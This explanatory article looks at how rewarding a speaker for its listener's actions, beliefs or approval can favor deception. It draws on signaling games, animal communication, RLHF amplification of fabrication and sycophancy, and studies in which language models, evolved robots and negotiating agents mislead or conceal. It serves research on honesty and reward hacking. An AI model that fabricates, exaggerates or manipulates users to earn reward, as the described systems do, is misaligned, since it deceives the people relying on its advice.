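# Training speakers on listener success: when the reward favors manipulating the listener over informing them

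## Rewarding a speaker for what the listener does

Training on listener success rewards an artificial speaker, such as a chatbot, a robot or a simple signaling program, for how a listener responds to its messages. The listener may be a person or another program, and the response may be an action, a belief or a judgment. Research papers often call the two parties sender and receiver. The trainer only has to observe the response, so the method does not require a list of correct messages. However, the trainer never checks the messages themselves, and both true and false messages can produce the rewarded response.

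An online shop could use a chatbot to advise customers on vacuum cleaners and reward it each time a customer buys, which is reward on action. One customer may buy after reading a correct comparison of two machines, and another after reading that only three are left when the warehouse holds four hundred. The chatbot gets the same reward for both sales, so accuracy affects the reward only to the extent that customers can detect inaccuracies.

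The shop could instead ask customers at the end of the chat whether the expensive model lasts longer than the cheap one, and reward the chatbot when they say yes. This is a reward on belief. If the expensive model does last longer, the reward encourages the chatbot to convince customers of a true claim, although an invented test result would work as well as a real one. If it doesn't, the chatbot can get the reward only by misleading them.

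To reward approval, the shop could use a star rating. Customers give it before the machine arrives, so they judge the advice largely by how it sounds, and a confident wrong answer can outscore a hesitant correct one. Finally, the shop could wait six months and check whether the machine suited the customer's home. Rewarding this outcome tracks accuracy most closely, since bad advice tends to lead to bad purchases. But the chatbot could still earn its reward with a false statement, for example if exaggerating the danger of dust mites gets an allergic customer to buy the right filter. Outcomes also arrive late and depend partly on luck.

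Designers measure a stand-in because what they care about is hard to define or observe. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes such cases with a phrase from the study of organizations, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns more of the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

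### A game in which both players win or lose together

Reward and accuracy coincide when speaker and listener have the same interests. The philosopher David Lewis described this case in 1969, and Skyrms (2008) explains it in *Signals*. Chance picks a state of the world, say rain or sun. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals, which have no meaning at the outset. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts, say taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. Each state has exactly one correct act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get the same positive payoff, and otherwise both get nothing.

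Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the two states are equally likely. A receiver who ignores the signals succeeds half the time. To succeed every time, the sender must use a different signal in each state, and the receiver must choose the right act for each signal. Lewis called such a pair of strategies a signaling system. The simplest game has two of them, because swapping the signals for both sender and receiver leaves every reward unchanged.

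In this game, getting the receiver to act as the sender intends amounts to informing the receiver. The sender gains only when the act fits the state. The receiver cannot see the state, so it can reliably choose a fitting act only if the signals indicate which state has occurred. A sender that gave the rain signal in sunshine would deprive both itself and the receiver of a payoff.

Skyrms counts transmission as successful when the receiver does what it would have done had it seen the state. Signals that vary with the state are not quite enough to ensure this. He points to a pairing in which the sender sends a different signal for each state, but the receiver chooses the wrong act every time. The signals carry as much information as they can, and both players earn nothing.

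Players with no understanding of the game can reach a signaling system through reward alone. Skyrms and *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) both describe the learning with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls that stand for signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act drawn. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. If every urn starts with two balls, one of each kind, a single success raises the chance of repeating that signal in that state from one half to two thirds. For the simplest game with equally likely states, Skyrms reports a proof that this process converges to a signaling system with probability one, even though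 the players are never rewarded for accuracy itself.

Neural networks can learn games of this kind too, though what the listener learns may be narrow. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which the speaker sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and emits a single symbol. The listener sees the same photographs in random order and points to one. Both earn a reward if it is the target. The networks learned to succeed, but Bouchacourt and Baroni later took networks trained on photographs, tested them on blobs of random noise, and found that they communicated nearly as well. The symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties, and evidently did not stand for categories such as "dog" or "car". So when both networks are rewarded for the listener's action, the speaker learns to inform the listener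 about whatever that action depends on, and perhaps about nothing else.

Having too few signals can also limit how often the players succeed. Skyrms notes that with three equally likely states, three acts and only two signals, the players can be right at most two thirds of the time, even if their interests agree completely.

When messages are only an aid to a larger task, success at the task does not prove that the agents communicated. Lazaridou and Baroni distinguish positive signaling, in which messages reflect what the sender has seen or done, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. Neither measures accuracy when interests differ, since a lie that successfully influences the receiver counts as positive listening.

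### The dispute over animal signals

Animals' interests often conflict, and biologists were debating what this means for communication before chatbots existed. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) begin with a 1978 paper by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. Dawkins and Krebs portrayed earlier students of animal behavior as treating signaling as cooperation, in which an animal makes its next move easy to predict and both sides benefit. They objected that natural selection favors whatever helps the individual that does it. They defined communication as one animal influencing another's senses so that the other's behavior changes to the first animal's advantage. The definition does not require signals to be true, and they expected any information that animals did share to be mostly false. Their signaler is in much the same position as the shop's chatbot under reward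 on action.

In a 1981 reply, Robert Hinde complained that Dawkins and Krebs had attacked a straw man. Earlier researchers, he argued, had stressed signals from animals torn between attack and retreat, and those animals could not have predicted their own next move. Searcy and Nowicki partly agree with him but still consider the cooperative view discredited.

The more serious reply concerned why a listener would respond at all, a question Searcy and Nowicki raise. If a signal contains, on average, nothing useful to receivers, selection will favor receivers that ignore it. The signaler then gains nothing by signaling, and the system should disappear. For example, if animals give way to whichever rival displays the greater readiness to fight, a cheat that always signals the maximum wins contests without fighting, and cheating spreads. Once cheats are common, receivers no longer benefit from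 giving way, and they evolve to disregard the display. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, calls this "sales resistance".

There is evidence that animal listeners adjust how they respond to signals. Supporters of the manipulation view had suggested that when a young primate is refused milk, its repeated harsh cries become so unpleasant that the mother readily nurses it. Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, answer that infants do get weaned, in part because mothers stop responding to the cries. They also note that vervet monkeys on the ground look up or run into a bush when they hear an eagle alarm, while those already in a bush typically do nothing. A sound that merely set off a reflex would not produce that difference. These observations are evidence against seeing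 the receiver as an automaton, but weaker evidence that any particular signal is true.

Six years later, Dawkins and Krebs gave the receiver a larger role in a second paper that paired the "manipulator" with a "mind-reader" that tries to anticipate it. Beecher now regards information and manipulation as two perspectives on one process, with information more useful where the sender's and receiver's interests coincide and manipulation more useful where they diverge.

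Signaling can be stable despite a good deal of dishonesty. According to Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, a signal at evolutionary equilibrium need only be reliable enough that responding to it beats ignoring it on average, and unreliable signals may persist if they exploit a bias in the receiver's senses. In a mathematical model from *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, plants can gain by signaling an attack that never happened, because neighboring competitors then waste resources on defense. Selection then favors neighbors that ignore the signal, so the dishonesty is transient, although false signals can in principle persist if they are rare enough for listening to remain worthwhile.

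The reply to Dawkins and Krebs also depends on listeners being able to change, over generations or from one encounter to the next. Somebody who buys a vacuum cleaner once in ten years has little chance to learn which shop assistants to distrust, and a fixed program that stands in for the listener during training cannot learn to distrust the speaker at all.

### Informing, manipulation and deception

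A speaker informs a listener by making the listener's beliefs more accurate. Manipulation is influencing the listener by means that work whether or not the listener ends up better informed, such as false claims, selective omission or pressure. Dawkins and Krebs used "manipulation" more broadly, for any signaling that benefits the signaler, including true signals.

For systems that act only through text, Kenton and colleagues propose a more detailed test. The person's response must benefit the system, and the message must have produced that response by bypassing the person's rational deliberation, leaving them with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressuring them with a penalty for refusal. They concede that this test is too broad, since it includes graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking and jokes that rely on a momentary false belief. They accept this because they would rather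 notice such behavior first and judge it afterwards.

Deception is causing a false belief in a way that benefits the speaker. Searcy and Nowicki explain it with an alarm call, which makes animals flee because it usually means a predator is near. A signaler deceives the others if it calls when there is no predator and gains when they flee. If it gains nothing, the false call is only an error. Kenton and colleagues apply this definition to AI and treat the gain as higher reward, which a designer can measure far more easily than a biologist can measure evolutionary fitness. They also count withholding a signal as deceptive, because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withholding because rival animals cannot expect cooperation from each other.

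Neither definition requires that the speaker intend to deceive. Philosophers have traditionally required it, but Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that requiring intent would exclude fireflies and butterflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey. Searcy and Nowicki add that a false alarm harms the receiver just as much whether or not the caller can form an intention. For AI, the argument is mainly practical. Researchers struggle to establish whether a model intends anything, but they can check whether a claim was false and whether it raised the reward.

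Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* identifies perfectly cooperative signaling that counts as manipulative and deceptive under theories that don't require intent, Skyrms's in particular. Kenton and colleagues likewise count white lies as deception. Calling a message deceptive therefore describes how it worked, not whether it harmed the listener.

If the vacuum cleaner chatbot promises a five-year warranty on a machine with a two-year warranty, that is deception if the promise increases sales and an error if it has no effect on them. If the chatbot cites laboratory tests when it was given no test results, that is a fabrication, meaning a claim presented as evidence that has no basis in the evidence the speaker was given. Warning a hesitant customer that an offer ends in ten minutes can be manipulation even if the warning is true, because it works through pressure.

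### How training changes what the speaker sends

A speaker can pick up any of these habits through reinforcement learning (RL), in which behavior that earns more reward becomes more frequent, as in the urn example above. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible replies to each prompt, and its base policy is the one it has before the training step under discussion. The trainer has the model produce replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Supervised learning compares each output with a known right answer, but RL needs only the score. If the score counts sales, RL treats a true reply and a false one the same when they sell equally well.

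People cannot score every reply in a long training run, so trainers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model then learns to score each reply so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is each reply's score. Equal scores mean an even split, and if A scores 0.2 higher than B, people prefer A about 55% of the time. If the raters failed to notice a falsehood, the scores will not reflect it.

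Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines the two and is a form of reward on approval. The trainer adjusts the model to produce replies that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. To keep the model from moving too far from the base policy, the trainer maximizes the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the base policy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to this penalty, while a small β keeps the model close to the base policy.

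If training finds the exact optimum of this objective, the result has a simple form. Each reply's old probability is multiplied by exp(βr) and divided by Z, the average of exp(βr) under the base policy, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Replies with higher reward gain at the expense of the others. Shapira and colleagues derive from this how the frequency of any behavior changes. Let g equal 1 for a message that contains a fabrication and 0 for a message that does not. The new share of fabrications is the average of g × exp(βr) under the base policy, divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves

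new share − old share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive when messages with a fabrication tend to have a higher exp(βr) than the rest. Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, but the algebra holds for any behavior that one can mark in a message, and for any fixed reward.

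Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's messages contain a fabrication before training, and that each of these earns a reward of 0.8 while every other message earns 0.6. At β = 5, the two kinds of message have weights of exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1, so the average weight, Z, is 0.2 × 54.6 + 0.8 × 20.1 ≈ 27.0. For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance is the share of messages with the behavior, times the share without it, times the difference in average weight between the two groups. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 34.5 ≈ 5.5. Dividing this by Z gives about 0.20, so the share of messages with a fabrication rises by about 20 percentage points, to 40%. At β = 10, it rises to 65%. If the two rewards are swapped, it falls to about 8% at β = 5.

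The reward in this example has no term for falsehood, but training will favor false messages as long as they tend to earn more. Invented figures might earn more because they sound precise, or because the real facts about the product are dull. The preference doesn't have to be strong. If 0.8 and 0.6 were scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model, raters would have chosen the fabricated message only 55 times out of 100.

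The result also depends on the base policy, because this kind of optimization amplifies behavior that is already present. Under the formula, the fabrication rate stays at zero if the base policy never fabricates, and a base rate of 1% of messages rises only to about 2.7% at β = 5 with the original rewards.

Average rewards can mislead when β is large, because the exponential gives great weight to the few messages that score highest. For example, if accurate messages all earn 0.6, while nine in ten fabrications earn 0.5 and the tenth earns 1.0, fabrications earn less on average (0.55). Training with a small β makes fabrications slightly less common, but training with a large β makes them the majority, as the last row of the table shows.

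| Rewards | Share before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications 0.8, other messages 0.6 | 20% | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| Fabrications 0.6, other messages 0.8 | 20% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Fabrications mostly 0.5 but sometimes 1.0, other messages 0.6 | 20% | 19% | 24% | 59% |

Shapira and colleagues present the result as an idealization that could change in practice, because real training only approximates the optimum and real reward models learn from limited data. The formula also assumes that the reward for each message stays fixed, which in the shop means that customers keep responding the same way. Once enough of them find out that the chatbot invents test results, a message containing an invented result might earn 0.6 or less instead of 0.8. Further training on the new responses would then discourage fabrication. If customers never find out, or if the trainer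 keeps using a reward model built from their earlier reactions, the first row of the table still applies.

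## A helpful speaker that gains by saying false things

A speaker with good aims may still gain from saying something false, as in the dust mite example. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) study this possibility in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, using a game small enough to work out by hand. They call the game a signaling bandit, after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a player chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

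The game has nine objects, one for each combination of three colors and three shapes. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Circles are worth 1, and the other two shapes 0 and −1. An object's worth is the sum of its color and shape values, so a green circle is worth 3. The listener faces three of the nine objects and takes one. Beforehand, the speaker sends one message that gives a single feature a value from −2 to 2, such as "green is worth 2". Six of the 30 possible messages are true.

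The speaker knows every feature's value and sees the three objects. The listener knows none of the values and believes whatever it hears. It cannot learn to distrust the speaker, because the game ends after one message. A message counts as accurate if it gives the feature's true value. In the Lewis game, knowing the state is the same as knowing the right act, whereas here the listener gets one general fact and has to apply it to the objects in front of it.

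### Three objectives for the speaker

The listener estimates each object's expected worth, treating any feature it has heard nothing about as worth 0 on average. It then chooses by a softmax rule, picking each object with probability proportional to exp(β × expected worth). At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the object it thinks best. Sumers and colleagues set β to 3, so the listener usually takes the object it thinks best but sometimes picks another.

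They compare three speakers. The belief speaker wants the listener's beliefs to be accurate, and the value it places on a message u is

U_belief = log P(w | u)

where w is the true set of feature values and P is the probability the listener gives to it after the message. A false message reduces that probability to zero, so this speaker never sends one. All true messages score the same, since each settles one feature, and it picks among the six at random. It may well announce that red is worth 0 when there is nothing red on offer.

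The action speaker wants the listener to take the single best object, a*. Its objective is

U_action = log π(a* | u)

where π is the listener's probability of choosing that object. This is a reward on action.

The combined speaker wants the listener to do well, whichever object it takes:

U_combined = Σ π(a | u) × R(a)

The sum runs over the available objects, and R(a) is the true value of object a. This reward is based on the outcome. The speaker's reward equals the listener's expected reward, so their interests cannot conflict.

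Each speaker has its own β and sends a message with probability proportional to exp(β × U). Sumers and colleagues calculated these probabilities without training the speakers. However, the rule has the same form as the optimum of RL training in the previous section when the base policy sends all 30 messages equally often, so the simulations indicate where such training would lead. That base policy, which would tell the truth 20% of the time, is a natural starting point for the simulations.

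### Why a false message can help

Suppose the listener faces three red objects, one of each shape, worth 1, 0 and −1. The speaker can truthfully say that circles are worth 1. The listener then expects 1 from the circle and 0 from the others, and picks the circle with probability e³ / (e³ + 2) ≈ 0.91. If the speaker instead says that circles are worth 2, the probability rises to e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2) ≈ 0.995. The false message raises the listener's expected reward from 0.86 to 0.99, and both the action speaker and the combined speaker prefer it.

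The exaggeration works here because the listener doesn't always choose the object it thinks best. If it did, it would choose the circle after either message. But a false message can also help because the speaker can send only one message. Suppose the three objects are a red one whose shape is worth 0, a red one whose shape is worth −1, and a blue circle, with total values of 0, −1 and −1. No single true message picks out the first object. The speaker's best truthful option is to warn against blue, which leaves the listener choosing at random between the two reds, for an expected reward of about −0.5. Falsely claiming that the first object's shape is worth 2 raises the expected reward to almost 0.

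In other choices, a true message and a false one work equally well. If one object is red and two are blue, the true "blue is worth −2" and the false "red is worth 2" both lead the listener to the red object with probability 0.995, so neither the action speaker nor the combined speaker favors the true one. The difference matters if the listener also uses the message in later choices. Averaged over all 84 possible sets of three objects, a listener that knows blue is worth −2 earns 0.96, while one that believes red is worth 2 earns 0, no more than it would by picking at random.

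### What the simulations found

In their first simulation, Sumers and colleagues recreated the Lewis game within their own game. One object had a high reward, the other two had none, and the speaker could choose between two true messages and two false ones. All three speakers behaved identically and always told the truth. We therefore cannot tell from such a game whether a speaker cares about beliefs or about actions, which is a reason for caution about the cooperative results in the previous section.

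The second simulation used the values above and averaged over all 84 sets of three objects. In the third, the speaker chose its message as if all nine objects were available, and the researchers again tested the listener on sets of three.

| Objects the speaker considers | Speaker | True messages | Listener takes the best object | Reward in the current choice | Average reward over all 84 choices |
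|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three on offer | Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| The three on offer | Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| The three on offer | Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| All nine | Action | 44% | 57% | – | 0.748 |
| All nine | Combined | 53% | 63% | – | 0.949 |

In the immediate decision, the action speaker's listener earned more than twice as much as the belief speaker's, although two thirds of the messages it heard were false. The combined speaker did even better and sent false messages nearly as often. Both speakers were truthful more often than a speaker that picks messages at random, which is truthful 20% of the time, so rewarding them for the listener's choices did make them more truthful, but not by much.

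The last column is weaker evidence against falsehood than it looks. The action speaker's messages helped the listener slightly less in other choices than the belief speaker's did (0.486 against 0.539), but these speakers sometimes send messages that score poorly on their own objectives. When Sumers and colleagues made them perfect optimizers, the action speaker told the truth 46% of the time and the combined speaker 49%. Their listeners earned 0.690 and 0.710 across all choices, well above the belief speaker's listener, so a well-chosen falsehood can be more useful than a random fact, even in choices it was not meant for. The belief speaker is a low bar, though, because a third of its messages concern features worth 0 and don't help the listener at all.

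Letting the speaker see all nine objects made it more truthful. The action speaker still promoted the green circle, the best object of all, sometimes by falsely saying that circles are worth 2. With perfect optimization, that message and the true "green is worth 2" scored equally, so half its messages were false. The combined speaker always said "green is worth 2", and its listener averaged 1.28 out of a possible 1.75.

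This is the main encouraging result, but it depends partly on how the game is built. A wider view removes falsehoods that point the wrong way, such as "red is worth 2", because they don't help the listener in other choices, but it doesn't remove exaggeration. Over all 84 choices, a listener told that circles are worth 2 averages 0.64, against 0.56 for one told the truth. The combined speaker is truthful because color matters more than shape and green is already at the top of the scale. If the scale went up to 3, "green is worth 3" would earn slightly more than the truth (1.285 against 1.277).

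Exaggeration can lead the listener to a worse choice once it has information about more than one feature. A listener that correctly values green at 2 but wrongly values circles at 2 as well would be equally likely to choose a red circle, which is worth 1, or a green object whose shape is worth 0, which is worth 2. If it had the correct value for circles, it would choose the green object 95% of the time. The simulations don't include this effect because the listener receives only one message.

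### If the listener discounts exaggeration

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that their listeners are literal, and a sensible listener might not be. Suppose a listener has learned that this speaker says "2" as often for features worth 1 as for features worth 2. It will take "circles are worth 2" to mean about 1.5, and in the example with three red objects it will pick the circle with probability 0.978. That is lower than the literal listener's 0.995 but higher than the 0.91 that results from telling the truth, so the speaker still gains by exaggerating.

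If the listener always reads 2 as 1, the speaker gains nothing by exaggerating, and a literally false message about circles leaves the listener with an accurate belief. But the listener will also undervalue green when the speaker truthfully says it is worth 2. Discounting changes what the speaker's words mean more than it makes the speaker honest, and some information is lost if one word has to cover two values. Discounting may end communication when animals with opposed interests exaggerate, but it needn't here, because the message still directs the listener toward something good.

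To discount correctly, the listener has to know what the speaker was trying to achieve. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, give the speaker a horizon H, the number of choices it expects the listener to make. The speaker sees only the first choice, and its objective becomes

U = U_present + (H − 1) × U_future

where U_present is the listener's expected reward in the choice at hand and U_future its average reward over all possible choices. This speaker can also give instructions, such as "take the red spotted mushroom". When H is small, it tends to give instructions or exaggerated descriptions. As H grows, it prefers true descriptions, which agrees with the third simulation, although the scale again stops at 2.

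The listener in this version infers the values by estimating how likely the speaker would have been to send the message under each possible set of values. If it knows the speaker's horizon H, it earns more in later choices than a literal listener does, and it gains most when the speaker considered only the present choice. If the speaker considered only that choice but the listener assumes a longer horizon, the listener infers too much from the message and does worse than a literal listener. Estimating the horizon along with the values largely avoids this loss. However, the speaker in these models still plans for a literal listener, so the models don't show what it would say if it knew the listener was correcting for it.

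### How people weigh truth against usefulness

People exaggerate less than the model predicts. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked participants to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three more that the guide could not. The 99 people who passed the checks produced 2,772 messages. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist had a single patch to visit and descriptions otherwise, as the theory predicts. But they regularly chose a true description, such as "spotted is worth 1", over a false one that would have earned the tourist more.

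Taking account of the guide's aims still helped. A literal listener would have averaged 0.79 in future patches, while one that inferred both the horizon and the values would have averaged 0.94. Most of this gain came from inferring more from instructions. Descriptions needed less correction because participants tended to tell the truth.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, measured the preference for truth directly in two experiments. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, later reused the design and described it in detail. Again the participant was a guide, and each tourist had to choose one of three mushrooms. In the first experiment, the guide picked one of the 30 messages. In the second, the guide saw a message and moved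 a slider between saying it and staying silent. Truth and usefulness conflicted in many of these messages. For example, "Red is worth 1" might be false but steer the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom, while a true message about spots might lead the tourist to a spotted blue one.

The researchers then fitted a speaker with the objective

U = λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

where usefulness is the tourist's expected reward and truth is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. A guide with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 only about the tourist's reward. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal encoding of the study on Hawkins's website, lists the fitted weights.

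| Experiment | Told to favor truth | No special instruction | Told to favor usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a message | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Saying a given message or staying silent | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Without special instructions, people weighed both truthfulness and helpfulness. In the second experiment, they were more willing to say something false the more it would help. The balance also depended on the task, with λ at 0.55 when people composed the message themselves and 0.75 when they only had to endorse one.

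Under the formula, replacing a true message with a false one lowers the weighted truth term by 2 × (1 − λ), so the falsehood has to raise the tourist's expected reward by at least 2 × (1 − λ) / λ. At λ = 0.55 that is about 1.6 points, a large gain when the best mushroom is worth 3. In the example with three red objects, saying that circles are worth 2 gains only 0.13, which is too little even at λ = 0.85, where the threshold is 0.35. The false message that resolved the coin toss gains about 0.5, which is enough only at λ = 0.85. The action and combined speakers have no such threshold, because their objectives don't reward truth for its own sake.

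Liu and colleagues gave the same tasks to language models that were current in early 2024. They could compare two of the models before and after RLHF, and this training on approval had made both more truthful and more useful when they chose their own message. The share of true messages rose from 63% to 91% for Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and from 41% to 59% for Meta's Llama 2. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained Mixtral model to reason before answering, its share of true messages fell to 57%, while its share of useful ones rose from 72% to 83%. The reasoning they examined focused on getting the tourist to the best mushroom. GPT-4, from OpenAI, was truthful practically every time and useful about 90% of the time, so the task seldom requires saying something false.

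GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, became much less truthful when its instructions changed. When Liu and colleagues let it reason and choose whether to send a given message or stay silent, 94% of the messages it agreed to send were true. They then told it that its job was to make sure tourists chose tasty mushrooms, and that it was allowed to lie. The share of true messages fell to 44%, and the tourists' expected reward barely changed.

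## Agents that learn to signal when their interests differ

The guides in the mushroom experiments wanted the tourists to do well. A shop's chatbot may have a slightly different goal from the customer's, such as selling a somewhat stronger vacuum cleaner than the home needs. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can tell a listener who knows how their goals differ. The messages in their model are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by sending them, they bind no one, and the listener cannot check them.

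### How much a biased speaker can credibly say

In the standard example, the speaker knows a number θ. The listener knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the shop, θ could be the suction power that the customer's home requires. The listener chooses an action a and wants it to match θ, while the speaker wants it to match θ + b:

listener's payoff = −(a − θ)²

speaker's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

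The speaker's reward depends on the listener's action, and b measures how far their interests differ. The listener knows b, so it can discount what the speaker says.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the speaker announces exact numbers. If the listener believes them, a speaker that sees 0.4 will announce 0.5. A listener that expects this will subtract 0.1, so the speaker will announce 0.6. The listener will then subtract 0.2. This continues indefinitely, so exact numbers never acquire a stable meaning.

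Vaguer messages can. Suppose the speaker says only whether θ is below or above a cutoff c. After "below", the listener's best action is the middle of the lower range, c/2. After "above", it is (1 + c)/2. The speaker sends whichever message brings the action closer to θ + b. It will respect the cutoff only if it is indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly c, which means that c + b must lie halfway between the two actions:

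c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

This gives c = ½ − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. The listener then chooses 0.15 after "below 0.3" and 0.65 after "above 0.3". A speaker that sees 0.25 wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the speaker truthfully says "below". With a cutoff of 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a speaker that saw 0.45 would falsely say "above".

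A third message isn't possible when b = 0.1. The same condition has to hold at every boundary, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive x. Three messages are possible only when b is below 1/12.

At b = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 0, and the range for "below" disappears. From there on, the listener chooses 0.5 whatever it hears. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates the term for machine learning as a channel that the agents ignore. (The result changes if the speaker can commit in advance to a rule for what it will say, a case known as Bayesian persuasion.)

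A listener that adapts in this way is no longer steered upward. Its actions average 0.5, the same as θ, so the speaker gains nothing on average from its bias. But information is lost, which hurts both sides. At b = 0.1, the listener's average squared error is 0.031, and full honesty would reduce it to 0. Full honesty would also cut the speaker's average loss from 0.041 to 0.010, but the speaker has no way to make its honesty believable.

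If the listener never adapts and takes every announced number literally, the speaker adds b each time, up to a maximum of 1, and the listener nearly always takes the action that earns the speaker the most reward.

| Conflict b | Messages that stay credible | Error of a listener that adapts | Error of a listener that believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
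| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

When the conflict is small, the gullible listener does better than the adaptive one, because a small, constant exaggeration harms it less than losing detail would. Gullibility becomes worse than ignoring the speaker only once b exceeds about a third. Adapting limits the damage, since the adaptive listener never does worse than it would without messages, however large the conflict.

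### Robots that signal near food

Crawford and Sobel's players know the game and reason about each other, but evolution can produce speakers and listeners that do neither. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) showed this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Colonies of ten robots searched an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others saw from a distance. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points at the poison. Their score did not depend on when they used their lights. A small neural network controlled each robot, and for 500 generations the researchers bred new robots from the more successful ones, with random mutations.

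The researchers varied how far the robots' interests agreed by forming colonies of either genetically similar or unrelated robots, and by selecting either the best colonies or the best individuals. When robots were related or selection worked on whole colonies, the blue light came to mark the food or, in some runs, the poison, and these colonies found more food than colonies without lights.

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved to light up far from the food. These colonies did worse than colonies that could not signal at all. The listeners could have prevented this by evolving to ignore blue light, but in 17 of 20 runs they still moved toward it. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction dates from the early generations, when robots flashed at random. Many robots gathered at the food, so most of the blue light came from there. Following the light therefore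 helped robots find food at first, and the speakers later exploited the attraction.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) examines this early stage more closely. The area around the food was too small for all ten robots, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. Again the robots first learned to find food while flashing at random, which gave away the food's location. Selection then favored robots that stayed dark there, and by the end about 60% of the robots never used their light near the food.

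However, the light never became completely uninformative. Mitri and colleagues explain that as fewer robots revealed the food, the light attracted fewer competitors, so a robot gained less by hiding the food. Selection against flashing weakened until random mutations balanced it. The listeners remained divided, with about a third strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoiding it. Measured by how accurately blue light predicted the location of food, competition mainly produced concealment. Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium also allows speakers to reveal very little.

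### Neural networks that bargain

Agents that bargain have reasons both to reveal what they want and to hide it. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two neural networks divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent knew the pool and its own value for each item, from 0 to 10, but not the other's values. The agents took turns for four to ten rounds. On its turn, an agent chose a division and could send a string of initially meaningless symbols. Either agent could end the game by accepting the other's latest division. If neither did, both got nothing.

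In one condition, the agents saw each other's proposed divisions, which were binding because the proposer had to honor any division the other agent accepted. In another, the proposals were hidden and the agents could communicate only through the symbols, which were non-binding ("cheap talk"). Self-interested agents each earned the value of the items they received. Prosocial agents each earned the sum of both agents' values, so their interests were aligned, as in the Lewis game.

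Self-interested agents learned to divide the items fairly when they could see each other's proposals. With only the symbols, they achieved 75% of the highest possible joint value, compared with 77% when they could not communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents achieved 99% with the symbols and 95% without communication.

To test whether messages carried accurate information, Cao and colleagues trained another network to recover the agents' private values from the transcripts. For prosocial pairs, it correctly identified the second mover's values 81% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. For self-interested pairs, it did so 25% of the time. So in the prosocial pairs, one agent described its values, and the other compared them with its own and proposed the division.

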